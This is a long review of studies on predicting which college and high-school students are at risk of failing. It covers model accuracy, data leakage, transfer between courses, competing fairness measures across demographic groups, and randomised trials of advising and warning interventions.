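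Several studies tested both prior grades and early coursework as predictors for the same students. The smallest, *Early Prediction of Academic Performance in a Database Course* (Balderas, Caballero-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), covered 131 students at a Spanish university.

| Course data | Records | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open University, day 56 | 32,593 | 0.82 | 0.86 (gradient boosting) |
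| American university, week 5 | 22,041 | 0.79 | 0.81 (random forest) |
| Zambian computing course | 284 | 0.80 | 0.76 (neural network) |
| Spanish database course | 131 | 0.81 | 0.81 (random forest) |

Gradient boosting, which did best in the first row, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Complex models did better on the two large datasets, by at most 0.04, but not on the two small ones. The small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, since the Spanish test group had only 26 students. Waiting from day 7 to day 21 improved the Open University predictions more than choosing gradient boosting over logistic regression did on day 56. For one course with a few hundred past students, there is little reason to use anything more complex than logistic regression, especially since an adviser can read the weights in a logistic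 regression and see what drove a score.

None of these comparisons includes a large language model. Phiri and colleagues came closest when they tried using what students wrote about their motivation. They turned the answers into word statistics, which changed the AUC from 0.715 to 0.716. They suggest trying a language model on these texts, but this would help only if the answers contain predictive information that the early marks don't.

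### The next cohort and other courses

A working system makes predictions about students who came after those it was trained on. Bird and colleagues reproduced this by testing on a later term. Osborne and Lang also tested their neural network on a different semester, but it was the one before the training semester. Its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.78 and its precision from 60% to 46%, so more than half of the flags in the second test were false alarms. Such declines may be due to changes in how people use the learning management software. Hubbard and Amponsah (2025), in *Feature Engineering on LMS Data to Optimize Student Performance Prediction*, examined how login and grade data at their institution had changed over the years, because such changes affect any model trained on earlier students.

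A university can also carry over what it learned from one cohort and adjust it for the next. Schwerter and colleagues did this in the German maths course with Bayesian updating, which gives each weight a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. Suppose the estimate for the weight of a quiz mark is −0.03, give or take 0.01, from last year's data and −0.01, give or take 0.02, from this year's first results. The two are averaged, with each counting in proportion to one over the square of its margin. The less certain estimate therefore counts for less, and the updated weight is −0.026. As more data arrive from the new cohort, the old estimate matters less.

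Schwerter and colleagues used six measures of weekly online work to model the second cohort with and without this head start. In week three, the head start cut wrong predictions by 22% and missed students by 38%. The test group had only about 81 students, so wrong predictions fell from roughly 27 to 21, and missed students from 13 to 8. A model that predicted the full range of grades improved even more in week two, when the head start raised its accuracy from 51% to 72%. Predictions counted as correct if they were within three steps on an 11-step grade scale. By week ten, the strongest versions of the head start increased the yes/no model's errors by 22%.

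There are two reasons to expect less from this method in practice. Schwerter and colleagues tried five strengths of head start and reported the best results for each week on the same test students, which favours combinations that did well by chance. More seriously, they trained the second cohort's models on three-quarters of that cohort, including final grades that nobody would have in week three. A live system would have to rely on the first cohort's model until the exam, and the comparison does not show how well that would work.

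Moving a model to another course is harder still. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* tested this on 389 students in three theoretical computer science courses in Germany. Two, one in logic and one in theoretical computer science, were at the same university, and the third was a logic course at a nearby university. All three used the same practice software. Within the first logic course, elastic net, a form of logistic regression that shrinks weights towards zero, reached an AUC of 0.81 by week four. Applied to the other course at the same university, the model did moderately well early and late in the semester but dropped almost to chance in between. At the other university, its predictions were generally close to random, although the subject was the same.

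Testing a model only on the course it was trained on can overstate how well it will work elsewhere. Random forests had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 on their training course, but on other courses they did no better than elastic net and often put nearly every student in the same category. A model this flexible can nearly memorize the data from 104 students, including patterns that don't recur in other classes.

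The same behaviour also meant different things at the two universities. At the first, students earned bonus points towards their exam grade by completing exercises. At the second, they needed a minimum number of points to sit the exam, and the instructor reported that many stopped once they had enough. A student who stops doing exercises in week ten may therefore be giving up at the first university, but may just have enough points at the second.

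The share of at-risk students also differed, at 56% in the first logic course and 14% in the second. Even after the researchers corrected the scores for calibration, the model overestimated risk at the second university. Suppose it had flagged 56% of the 148 students there, or 83 people. At most 21 of them could have been at risk, so at least 62 of the flags would have been false alarms, even if the model had ranked the students perfectly. A college that buys a model trained elsewhere should therefore check it against its own past results before showing anyone a score.

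### What makes results look too good

The most dramatic error is leakage, in which a model uses information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. Suppose a researcher wants to predict final results from the first 14 days of data, but counts each student's submissions over the whole course before cutting the data down to that period. A student who withdraws in week five submits nothing afterwards, so her low total reveals the outcome. Lê and colleagues deliberately put leaks like this into their own data. The AUC of a random forest on day 7 rose from 0.72 to 0.97, and leaked assessment data alone raised it to 0.96. An almost perfect prediction after one week is therefore a reason to check the data for leakage.

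Leakage can be hard to spot even in published work. The model in Balderas and colleagues' study uses total activity over the entire academic year, although the title includes "early prediction" and the paper concludes that identifying at-risk students in the first month is feasible. Activity in the first four weeks was only the sixth most important signal, and the paper leaves a test restricted to those weeks for future work. The model found 13 of 16 failing students, which gives the headline recall of 81%. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 96%.

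The Zambian model has a milder version of this problem. It is supposed to make predictions by week five, but its indicator of activity on the course site covers the whole semester, so a student who first logged in during week ten would count as active. This probably did little to inflate the results, because the early marks alone had an AUC of 0.72 in cross-validation, and adding the activity indicator and all the background data raised it by less than 0.02.

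Splitting records at random also makes predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice. Phiri and colleagues mixed four year groups together and set aside 30% of the students for testing, so the model trained on classmates of the students it was tested on. The exam failure rate rose from 20% in 2018–19 to 63% in 2019–20, the first pandemic year. Because the data marked pandemic years, the model could learn from some students in those years how badly the others would do. In a real pandemic year, nobody would have known that by week five. Lê and colleagues also split their records at random and name more realistic splits as a next step. In a related paper, *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R* (Le, Abel and Laforge, 2026), the same researchers kept whole course runs apart, using 15 for training, 2 for tuning and 5 for testing.

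As in Maya's class, a respectable accuracy may be no better than flagging nobody. Osborne and Lang's 88% is barely above the roughly 86% they would have got by flagging nobody. In the other semester, their neural network was 86.2% accurate, slightly below the 86.7% for flagging nobody, but it still helped identify students at risk, because 46% of those it flagged failed, compared with 13% of all students.

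Researchers can also make a model look better than it is by adjusting its cut-off after seeing the test results. In the German transfer study, matching the cut-off to each course's share of at-risk students improved predictions substantially, but the researchers took those shares from the final results and call this a best case. A fair test would set the cut-off using the previous year's results and keep it fixed.

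### From a prediction to advice

All of these studies score past students, so they can't show whether flagging a student would have helped. Phiri and colleagues accept false alarms for 41% of passing students because they consider giving unneeded support much less harmful than missing a failing student. That may be right, but their study has no data on what happens to students after they are flagged. They had only planned to trial a dashboard for teachers.

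Le and colleagues built a system that uses a predictive model to suggest what students could do to improve their chances of passing. For each student, it searches for the least demanding set of extra activities, such as reviewing quizzes or attending a support session, that would raise the predicted chance of passing the next assessment above a target. It then checks that the student has time to complete the plan before the deadline. They explicitly do not claim that the plans would improve results. The model learned from students who chose to open quizzes, perhaps often because they were keeping up with the course. If a student opens three more because an adviser told her to, her predicted chance of passing will rise whether or not she has learned anything.

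## Whether prediction errors fall evenly across groups of students

An AUC summarises a model's performance across a whole class, so two models with the same AUC can make mistakes about different students. Most of the students one model wrongly flags may come from poor families, while the other may miss most of the older students who drop out. Researchers call such differences algorithmic bias, but they measure it in several ways, and the same model can look biased against a group on one measure and in its favour on another.

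### Three tests of fairness

One test is *equal flag rates*, which requires the system to flag the same share of every group. Another is *equal error rates*. Among students who are going to pass, the share who get a false alarm should be the same in every group, and so should the share of failing students whom the system misses. The third is *equal meaning*, which requires a score of 35% to go with the same failure rate in every group, so that an adviser can read every student's score the same way. Computer scientists call these tests statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups.

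A model can rarely pass all three, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose a college has 500 part-time students, of whom 40% fail, and 500 full-time students, of whom 10% fail. In both groups, its model flags 80% of the students who fail and 20% of those who pass.

| | Part-time | Full-time |
|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 60 | 90 |
| Share of the group flagged | 44% | 26% |
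| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 31% |

The error rates are the same for part-time and full-time students, but the two groups are flagged at different rates, and a flag is less often correct for full-time students. An adviser who phones a flagged part-time student usually has reason to worry, while more than two-thirds of the flagged full-time students would have passed anyway.

To make the flags equally reliable for both groups without missing more failing students, the college would have to cut the false alarms among full-time students from 90 to 15. Part-time students who pass would then be six times as likely to get a false alarm as full-time students who pass (20% against 3.3%). To flag both groups at the same rate without changing the total number of flags, the college would have to flag 175 students in each group. Only 50 full-time students fail, so at least 125 of their flags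 would be false alarms, and the college would miss at least 25 failing part-time students. When base rates differ, a system can have equal flag rates and equal error rates only if its flags are no better than random.

Precision depends on the base rate, as in the earlier example with four grade thresholds. In any group,

odds that a flag is right = (recall ÷ false alarm rate) × odds of failing.

Recall divided by the false alarm rate is 4. The odds of failing are 200 to 300, or 0.67, for part-time students and 50 to 450, or 0.11, for full-time students. Multiplying these odds by 4 gives the odds that a flag is right, which are 2.67 (73%) for part-time students and 0.44 (31%) for full-time students. As long as the error rates are equal for both groups, a sixfold difference in the odds of failing produces a sixfold difference in the odds that a flag is right. A better model raises both percentages,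 but they become equal only if the model is perfect.

The same conflict arises if we start by requiring a score to mean the same thing in both groups. In a hypothetical college, a model gives every student a risk score of either 64% or 4%, and both scores match the actual failure rates in each group. Among part-time students, 300 get the high score and 192 of them fail, while 200 get the low score and 8 of them fail. Among full-time students, 50 get the high score and 32 of them fail, while 450 get the low score and 18 of them fail. The college flags everyone with the high score, whichever group they are in. This wrongly flags 36% of the part-time students who pass, but only 4% of the full-time students who pass. It also misses 4% of the part-time students who fail and 36% of the full-time students who fail.

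McConvey and colleagues cite two general proofs of such conflicts, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. Unequal error rates are therefore not enough to establish a fault in the model, because unequal base rates alone could produce them. This applies to all the audits below, since base rates differ in each.

### College completion in the United States

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) predicted which students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. They used data from a national study of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, which recorded their education up to eight years after they should have left high school. They built four types of model with 27 common inputs, including family background, grades and features of the high school. They trained each model on 80% of the students, tested it on the rest and averaged the results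 over 30 random splits. The four types were about equally accurate, at 77% on average.

The paper counts a degree as the "positive" result, so its "false negatives" are false alarms and its "false positives" are missed students. These are the random forest's results, with the last two columns worked out from the others:

| Group | No degree | False alarms | Missed students | Flagged | Precision |
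|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | 12% | 63% |
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | 18% | 53% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | 40% | 66% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | 40% | 74% |

(The flag rates that the paper reports are within three points of these.)

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, but this is true only among students who graduated. The random forest wrongly predicted that 19% of Black graduates would fail, compared with 12% of White graduates. Among students who did not graduate, it was much more accurate for Black and Hispanic students. These differences roughly cancel out, and the figures in the table imply that the forest was right about 73% of White students, 75% of Black students and 76% of Asian and Hispanic students.

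The forest also seems to have underestimated the risk for White and Asian students more than it overestimated the risk for Black students. It flagged 40% of Black students, close to the 44% who did not get a degree, but only 18% of White students, compared with the 28% who did not get one.

Which of these errors does more harm depends on what happens to flagged students. If a college uses the predictions for admissions, or to steer students towards easier subjects, false alarms deny Black and Hispanic students places they could have made good use of. If flagged students get tutoring, the same errors send more help to these groups, while White and Asian students who were going to drop out but were never flagged miss out. Gándara and colleagues also note the extra help, but warn that staff may come to treat minority students as likely to fail.

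Some of the difference may come from the models' inputs. Education Week (2024), reporting on the research, notes that college entrance exam scores predict later results well but also correlate closely with race, and that a low score can be a less accurate sign that a Black or Hispanic student will not finish.

Gándara and colleagues then tried four corrections. Giving extra weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups did little, so a shortage of such examples is probably not the main cause. Altering the other inputs so that they revealed less about a student's race helped more, especially for Black students. The most effective correction built a fairness requirement into the training itself, but it did not remove the gaps. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) also favour corrections made during training over changes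 to the data beforehand. The fourth correction used a second model to adjust the first one's predictions, which narrowed the gaps in error rates and raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Fairness requirements usually reduce accuracy slightly, so a gain that large is a reason to check for leakage.

### Community colleges in Virginia

*Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers studied Black and White students at Virginia's community colleges, using one model to predict whether a student would pass a course with at least a C and another to predict whether they would complete a degree or certificate. Both were logistic regressions that left out race. The course model used 287 inputs and was trained on 4.4 million course records up to autumn 2018, then tested on about 754,000 records from 2019.

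Bird and colleagues tested whether the same score meant the same chance of success for Black and White students. Among students with low predicted chances of success, Black students did worse than White students with the same score. The models therefore underestimated the risk for Black students, and a college that relied on them would help some White students and pass over Black students at higher risk. But the researchers add that if they had compared false alarm rates, as most earlier studies did, they too would have concluded that the models were too pessimistic about Black students.

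The national data show the same reversal. Black graduates were more likely than White graduates to get a false alarm, yet flags were correct 74% of the time for Black students and 53% of the time for White students. Both measures are valid. False alarm rates show how often students who were going to succeed are flagged, while the comparison at equal scores identifies which students would be next to get help.

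A model that doesn't use race can easily go wrong in this way. Suppose that among students with a certain set of grades and credits, 33% of the Black students and 25% of the White students fail, for reasons that do not appear in the college's records. If the two groups are the same size, the model gives every student a score of 29%. At Maya's university that is just below the 30% cut-off, so nobody phones the Black students, although their real risk is above the cut-off.

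The size of the bias depends on the model and on how many students the college flags. In the journal version, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) report that the bias in the degree model was more than five times as large when the college flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of students as when it flagged the lowest-scoring half. In the course model, the bias was larger when the college flagged the lowest-scoring half. In the 2023 version, the ratio for the degree model was nearly four and the bias in the course model was roughly constant, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

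Bird and colleagues also found that the AUC was about 3% lower for Black students in the course model and 1% lower in the degree model. Neither training on a sample with more Black students nor using separate models for different courses and programmes reduced the bias much. The bias was more than twice as large among new students as among returning ones. Black students tended to have shorter enrolment histories, so the models had less data about them. Bird and colleagues suggest collecting better data.

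### Age, gender and residency in Ontario

McConvey and colleagues had no data on race and no usable data on income, so their audit of the Ontario college compares students by age, gender and residency. Their predictions used only what the college knew at enrolment. The audit covered 168,550 students, with separate models for the 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international students. On 42,138 records kept for testing, the AUC was 0.86. As before, failing means not finishing the programme in the allowed time. This paper also counts success as the positive result, so the table restates its error rates in terms of failure.

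| Group | Flagged | False alarms | Missed students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 24% | 8% | 44% |
| International | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Under 25 | 21% | 6% | 43% |
| 25 to 35 | 9% | 2% | 62% |
| Over 35 | 9% | 3% | 67% |
| Men | 23% | 7% | 41% |
| Women | 12% | 3% | 56% |
| Gender unknown | 55% | 33% | 29% |

The two residency groups show the conflict between the tests. The published rates imply that 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not finish on time. They also imply that about 79% of the flags on domestic students were correct, compared with 81% of those on international students. Flags were therefore about equally reliable in both groups, even though the error rates were unequal.

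The table also shows that the model did not flag two-thirds of the students over 35 who failed to finish on time, so an adviser would not hear about them. The last row covers non-binary students and those whose gender was not recorded, whom the college had grouped together. Only 42 of them were in the test data, and the 33% false alarm rate means that the model wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 who succeeded. The group is so small that the true rate could be very different, and no model can learn much about these students.

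Colleges mostly buy early warning systems, and their contracts usually forbid them to inspect or retrain the model. If they find a gap, they can only adjust the results. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of doing this, all of which work after the model has made its predictions:

| Correction | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Searches for a single cut-off with the best mix of fairness and accuracy | Domestic flags fell from 24% to 21%; international flags stayed the same |
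| Decoupled classifiers | Readjusts the scores separately for each group | 23 predictions changed for age, none for gender or residency |
| Reject option | Removes flags near the cut-off in a group marked as disadvantaged and adds them in other groups | The residency gap widened |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses the predictions that most favour or disfavour a group until the gap is small | False alarms nearly vanished for men and women, but missed students rose to 73% and 84% |
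| Bias mitigation | Estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces it if the change is large | The residency gap widened |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that about half of its members count as likely to succeed | About half of all students got a flag |

The phrase "fairness theatre" in the paper's title refers to results like those from the modification with bias scores. A college dashboard comparing false alarms among men and women would show almost perfect equality, because the method took thousands of students off the advisers' lists, including many who were going to drop out.

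Reject option and bias mitigation both require a disadvantaged group to be specified, and McConvey and colleagues' versions picked the smallest group. For residency, this was international students, who were already flagged far less often than domestic students. Reject option lowered the flag rate for international students slightly, from 8.4% to 7.9%, and raised the rate for domestic students from 24% to 29%. Bias mitigation removed flags from 706 international students and changed nothing for domestic students. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. The paper's error rates imply that about 580 of the 706 did not finish on time, so a correction meant to favour these students would have denied most of them a chance of help.

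McConvey and colleagues then ran both methods again, treating the group with the most flags as disadvantaged. Reject option now narrowed the gap in flag rates from 16 points to 9, but it missed 50% of the struggling domestic students instead of 44%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because their version worked only for a minority. The researchers point out that a high flag rate does not prove disadvantage either, and that a college should decide with its students and staff which group is disadvantaged.

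These results show more about what can go wrong when a college applies the six methods without considering its own students than about the methods in general. The researchers chose the smallest group when they adapted the methods, and a college that knew its own figures could choose differently. They also chose the target of half in the last method. If they had aimed for 80% of each group, the method would have flagged about 20%, which advisers could manage.

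McConvey and colleagues could not run the corrections on the commercial system, so they built a replica from the same college's data with the same broad type of model. They had no figures on the real system's scores or flag rates, so they cannot tell whether the two would flag the same students, and they offer the error rates only as an indication of scale. The real system may do worse, because they balanced the replica's training data and a supplier might not. Their more general findings depend less on the replica. A college that sees only scores has little room to correct them, and a rule that assumes the smaller group is disadvantaged will fail wherever that group is better off.

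### Race, income and age as inputs

*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, recommends that models not use demographic information, such as race, income or age, to make predictions. It recommends using this information instead to check whether a model is less fair to some groups, by comparing error rates across them.

Researchers who want to include demographic data often argue that it makes predictions more accurate. Baker and colleagues cite one study in which race substantially improved predictions of college grades, and others in which demographic data made no difference or made predictions worse. This may be partly because models with many other inputs have less to gain. In Virginia, adding race reduced the bias of the course model without harming its overall performance, but had the opposite effect on the degree model.

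Yu and colleagues, whom Baker and colleagues quote at length, found little benefit from adding demographic data to a dropout model but still favoured including it, for a reason that does not depend on accuracy. Minority students face worse conditions, and leaving race out of the model may make the effects of those conditions look like the result of the students' own behaviour. For instance, a school leader who reads that suspended pupils drop out may not ask why the school suspends Black pupils more often.

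Baker and colleagues reply that naming race can also mislead. A teacher may conclude that the pupil's culture is to blame, or that there is nothing to be done. They have several practical objections too:

- A school cannot change a student's race, and usually cannot provide housing for a homeless one. Once homelessness is in the model, poor attendance may count for less, although attendance is something the school can work on.
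- The model may learn from unfair decisions. At a conference, researchers explained that race improved their predictions of course grades because students from a disadvantaged group got lower grades for the same assignment marks and participation. Telling the instructors that these students were "at risk" would not have made the grading fairer.
- Students from advantaged groups can lose out. A wealthy White student who is failing courses and skipping classes may get a reassuring score because others like him usually graduate.
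- Categories such as "Asian" cover people with very different circumstances, and some groups are too small for a model to learn anything about them.

The first objection is partly about what advisers see, and a college could use a fact in the score without showing it to them as a reason. The Virginia course model is a harder case for Baker and colleagues. Checking its errors by race would reveal that it underestimates Black students' risk, but the remedy that worked was making the model take account of race. A college that left race out would knowingly keep the error unless better data removed it. Their position is more convincing for the degree model, where adding race made matters worse. A college probably has to test both versions on its own records, which it can do only if it collects data on students' race.

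A developer can also use race during training to penalise unequal errors without making it an input to individual predictions, an approach Baker and colleagues consider promising. The most effective correction in Gándara and colleagues' study worked this way. The approach cannot satisfy all three tests, so the developer still has to decide which gaps to close.

Even when race is removed from a model's inputs, other inputs can still carry information about it. Where people of different races live in different areas, a postcode can provide much of the same information. McConvey and colleagues mention first language and source of funding as other possible proxies. They kept age, gender and funding as inputs partly because removing a characteristic can leave its proxies in place, and partly because the college's own system used them.

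Baker and colleagues distinguish such proxies, which predict failure only because they indicate a student's group, from what they call mediating variables. A mediating variable may also be more common in one group, but it contributes to failure itself. Poverty can cause absences, for example, and absences make dropping out more likely for rich and poor students alike. One way to tell the two apart is to compare students from the same background. If poor students with many absences fail more often than poor students with few, attendance has predictive value beyond its link to poverty. If postcode doesn't predict failure among students of the same race and income, it was only a proxy.

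Many signals reflect both a pupil's demographic group and circumstances that schools can change. American schools have punished Black pupils more harshly than White pupils for the same behaviour, so a suspension partly reflects a pupil's race. But suspensions also make pupils miss lessons, and schools can choose to suspend fewer children. Baker and colleagues would therefore allow disciplinary records as an input to a prediction model, ideally with a note to staff about the unequal punishment.

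### Judging a student by the record of others

Even a model that passed every possible test of fairness between groups would be open to an objection about individuals. Maya's score depends on how earlier students with similar records did. If it is based only on her age, postcode and parents' education, the university has not considered anything she has done. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong partly because it fails to treat people as the product of their own past efforts and as agents who will make their own choices. Flagging a student because of group membership seems to fail in the same way.

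Early warning systems are easier to defend under other accounts of wrongful discrimination. A university that flags students in order to help them need not be hostile to them or think them inferior, and it may do most good for those who are worst off. An insurer, by contrast, identifies high-risk customers to charge them more or turn them away. But help can also be a burden. If a flagged student must take a bridging course or fewer modules, a false alarm wastes her time and money, and she can reasonably ask what she did to deserve it.

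The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that the alternative to risk profiles treats students any more as individuals. Suppose the university replaced its profiles with an entrance test. A poor mark would count as a warning only because earlier students with poor marks had often failed, so the test relies on a generalisation too. Some students would also fail the test who would have done well on the course.

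There is still a difference. The test at least looks at something Maya did, and she could have done it better. A profile built from her age and background would assign the same risk to anyone who shared them, and the university could work it out without ever meeting her. This makes the objection a matter of degree, and suggests three changes to the design of a system:

- Use signals that reflect choices, effort and achievement, such as a completed study timetable or use of the library, in preference to gender or ethnicity.
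- Use signals that can change. A student whose risk depends on her background will have the same score six months later, however hard she has worked.
- Compare the student with her own past behaviour, for instance by checking whether she is studying less than she did last month.

Predictors based on behaviour would make a score easier for a student to influence, and probably more useful to an adviser. But behaviour also depends on students' circumstances, which are unequal. If a student misses an assignment because she works nights, the model will count it as a lack of effort. Some of the risk also comes from the institution, and students can't fix a badly designed programme by changing their behaviour. At one distance-learning provider, the programme and the term in which students enrolled were among the three strongest predictors of success.

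The problem would not disappear if universities left prediction to teachers. A teacher who worries about a quiet student is also generalising from earlier students, and has biases of her own. Experts who overrule a system do not always improve on it. Vuong and colleagues examined Cognitive Tutor, a maths program that makes pupils master each unit before starting the next. About 85% of teachers reordered or skipped units, and the results suggested that their pupils learned less as a result. But choosing the next maths unit is a narrower task than judging why someone is falling behind, and a teacher who knows that Maya was ill in the week of the quiz has information that the model lacks.

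## Whether flagging students improves their results: trials and comparisons

If Maya's adviser phones her and she passes, nobody can tell whether the call made the difference. A university can find out whether calls help a large group of students by running a randomised trial. Advisers phone a random half of the students above the cut-off, and the university compares their pass rate with that of the other half, the control group. Because the halves are chosen at random, motivation, illness and night shifts are spread roughly evenly between them, so a gap too large to be luck must come from the calls. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

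Most students in a control group still have a tutor, a counsellor or an email listing the services available, so a trial measures what the flag, or the help that comes with it, adds to this support.

### Showing staff who is at risk

In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak and colleagues (2021) describe a randomised trial at a large Dutch university that tested whether first-year students benefit when counsellors have information about each student's risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling that drew on it neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance. They suggest that counsellors may also need recommended ways of counselling these students and feedback that the students can act on.

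Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested a fuller system in 73 American high schools, with 37,671 students in their first or second year. They assigned 37 schools at random to adopt a seven-step process for finding and supporting students at risk of not graduating. The other 36 carried on with their usual methods and had to wait a year for the system. These were the results after the first year:

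| Share of students who | With the system | Control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed 10% or more of school | 10% | 14% | yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | yes |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | no |
| Were suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | no |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | no |

The original report clearly states that the trial reduced course failure, though later summaries disagree about whether it did. Five percentage points amount to about 930 of the 18,634 students in schools with the system.

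The reason is less clear. Nearly all the schools carried out little of the seven-step process. Schools with the system were more likely than control schools to have a dedicated team for at-risk students, but they did not review their data more often or offer more help or different kinds of it. The teams may have made better use of existing help. Teachers who knew that the school was counting failed courses may also have changed a few Fs to Ds, and the published results do not rule this out.

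*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in 41 high schools of an early warning system with extra staff time. Schools in the treatment group got a half-time facilitator with a background in education or social work. According to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, the facilitator brought the warning data to a team of school staff and worked with them on a plan for each flagged ninth-grader. The trial measured attendance and course passing, much as Faria and colleagues did.

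Both trials measured these outcomes because they predict graduation. But as Faria and colleagues point out, the evidence for that link is correlational, so nobody knows whether more pupils will graduate if a school reduces course failures.

### Warning the students themselves

An automatic message costs almost nothing to send, but it leaves the student to work out what to do. Hellings and Haelermans tested automatic feedback with 556 first-year students on a Dutch programming course. They offered a random half of them a dashboard that showed, among other things, their predicted chance of passing. These students became more active on the course site but did no better in the final exam, even though the earlier studies of clicks and logins found that online activity predicts grades.

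*Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated warning emails sent to students at a German university who had a high estimated probability of dropping out. On average, the emails had no significant effect. Students who had been active before the warning, particularly those outside science and engineering, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students did not respond. In programmes with a fixed structure, the probability of dropping out rose slightly.

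These reactions are consistent with each other. A student who learns that she is at risk of failing can drop a course or two and concentrate on the rest, which should help her grades, but in a programme with a fixed sequence of courses this may leave her behind her year group. However, the study found no effect on average, and comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance, so the increase in dropout needs to be confirmed in other studies. The estimates also depend on how similar the students who got an email were to those who didn't.

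A personal message may work better than an automatic one. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) describes a trial by Herodotou and colleagues at the Open University. The researchers randomly chose which students with a 31% to 40% predicted chance of completing would receive motivational contact from the university. Significantly more of the contacted students stayed. Distance learners may have little other contact with staff, so a message could mean more to them than to a student who sees a tutor every week.

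### Adding phone calls, advisers and case managers

TASO, a British research centre concerned with access to higher education and student success, compares two responses to inactive students in *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023). Nottingham Trent's system raises an alert when a first-year student has not logged in, attended, borrowed a book or entered a building for ten days in a row, or 14 days for older students. In autumn 2022, 2,207 students triggered an alert. About half were due up to two attempts at a coaching phone call, the university's normal practice. The others got an email inviting them to request a call.

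In the first group, 41% of students answered the phone. In the email group, 50 of 1,162 students booked a call, and 3% of the group spoke to someone. Despite this difference, the two groups' engagement was almost identical. In each, 41% of students triggered another alert that term. In the ten days after the first alert, students attended only 13% of their timetabled sessions in one group and 14% in the other. The trial had no group without any contact, so it can't show whether the alerts themselves help. It does suggest that the university could have replaced most of its calls with an email without losing much.

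A similar trial, TASO's *Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023), covered 514 flagged students in business, law and management. All of them got an email about available support, and a random half also got a text message and a phone call. At week nine, 58% of the engagement ratings in both groups were red, the worst colour. The trial was not a very good test of phone calls, because the first caller was newly trained and the second round of calls came in week nine, too late to have much effect on that week's ratings. In an earlier pilot, only 6% of students had said the call was no use at all, which shows that students' opinions of a service are a poor guide to its effects on behaviour.

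*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) tested an intensive advising program called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). It followed 10,037 students from low-income families, or whose parents had not been to college, for six years after they entered 11 large American public universities in 2016. A random half had a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who reviewed their degree plans, received alerts when a student went off track and contacted students without waiting to be asked. Control students had ordinary advising, with larger caseloads, shorter meetings and less outreach. In both groups, 70% graduated. The share who had graduated or were still enrolled was 76% with MAAPS and 77% without.

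*Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) tested a programme that gave each high school pupil a professional case manager, tutoring, contact with families and careers help. The trial covered 2,528 ninth-graders from two poor urban districts, all with at least two of six risk factors, such as failing two core courses or missing 20 to 50 days of school. The programme offered places to 1,575 of them in random order until it was full. The rest could still use the districts' counsellors, social workers and tutors. The offer of a place did not raise the four-year graduation rate, which was 73% in the control group.

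This table gives the effects of the extra support in these four trials. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Trial | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham Trent | Engagement over the next ten days, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.02 | −0.04 to +0.08 |
| Nottingham Trent | Engagement early in the next term, same scale | −0.04 | −0.12 to +0.03 |
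| Sheffield Hallam | Share of ratings that were red (lower is better) | +0.3 points | −4 to +5 points |
| MAAPS | Graduated within six years | 0 points | about −2 to +2 points |
| Case managers | Graduated within four years | −1.4 points | −5.3 to +2.5 points |

(The MAAPS interval is a rough calculation from the size of the groups, and the others follow from the published standard errors.)

Two of these averages combine very different local results. At Georgia State University, which led the MAAPS project, 68% of students with a MAAPS adviser graduated, compared with 61% of control students (p = 0.018, meaning luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 1.8% of the time). Georgia State was the only university to continue the programme for six years instead of three. Rossman and colleagues blame the lack of results elsewhere on the shorter duration, problems with delivery and the pandemic.

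That may be right, but with 11 universities there are 11 chances of a lucky result. If MAAPS had no effect anywhere, the chance that at least one university would show a gap this significant, in either direction, is about 18%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, reports no significant effect on degrees at any of the 11 after four years.

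Nearly all of the gain at Georgia State came from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with MAAPS and 55% without, compared with 69% and 68% for other students. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited partly because advisers did more for them, recording an average of 47 actions per student over four years, compared with 42 for other students. That difference in support is unlikely to explain much of the difference between a 15-point gain and a one-point gain.

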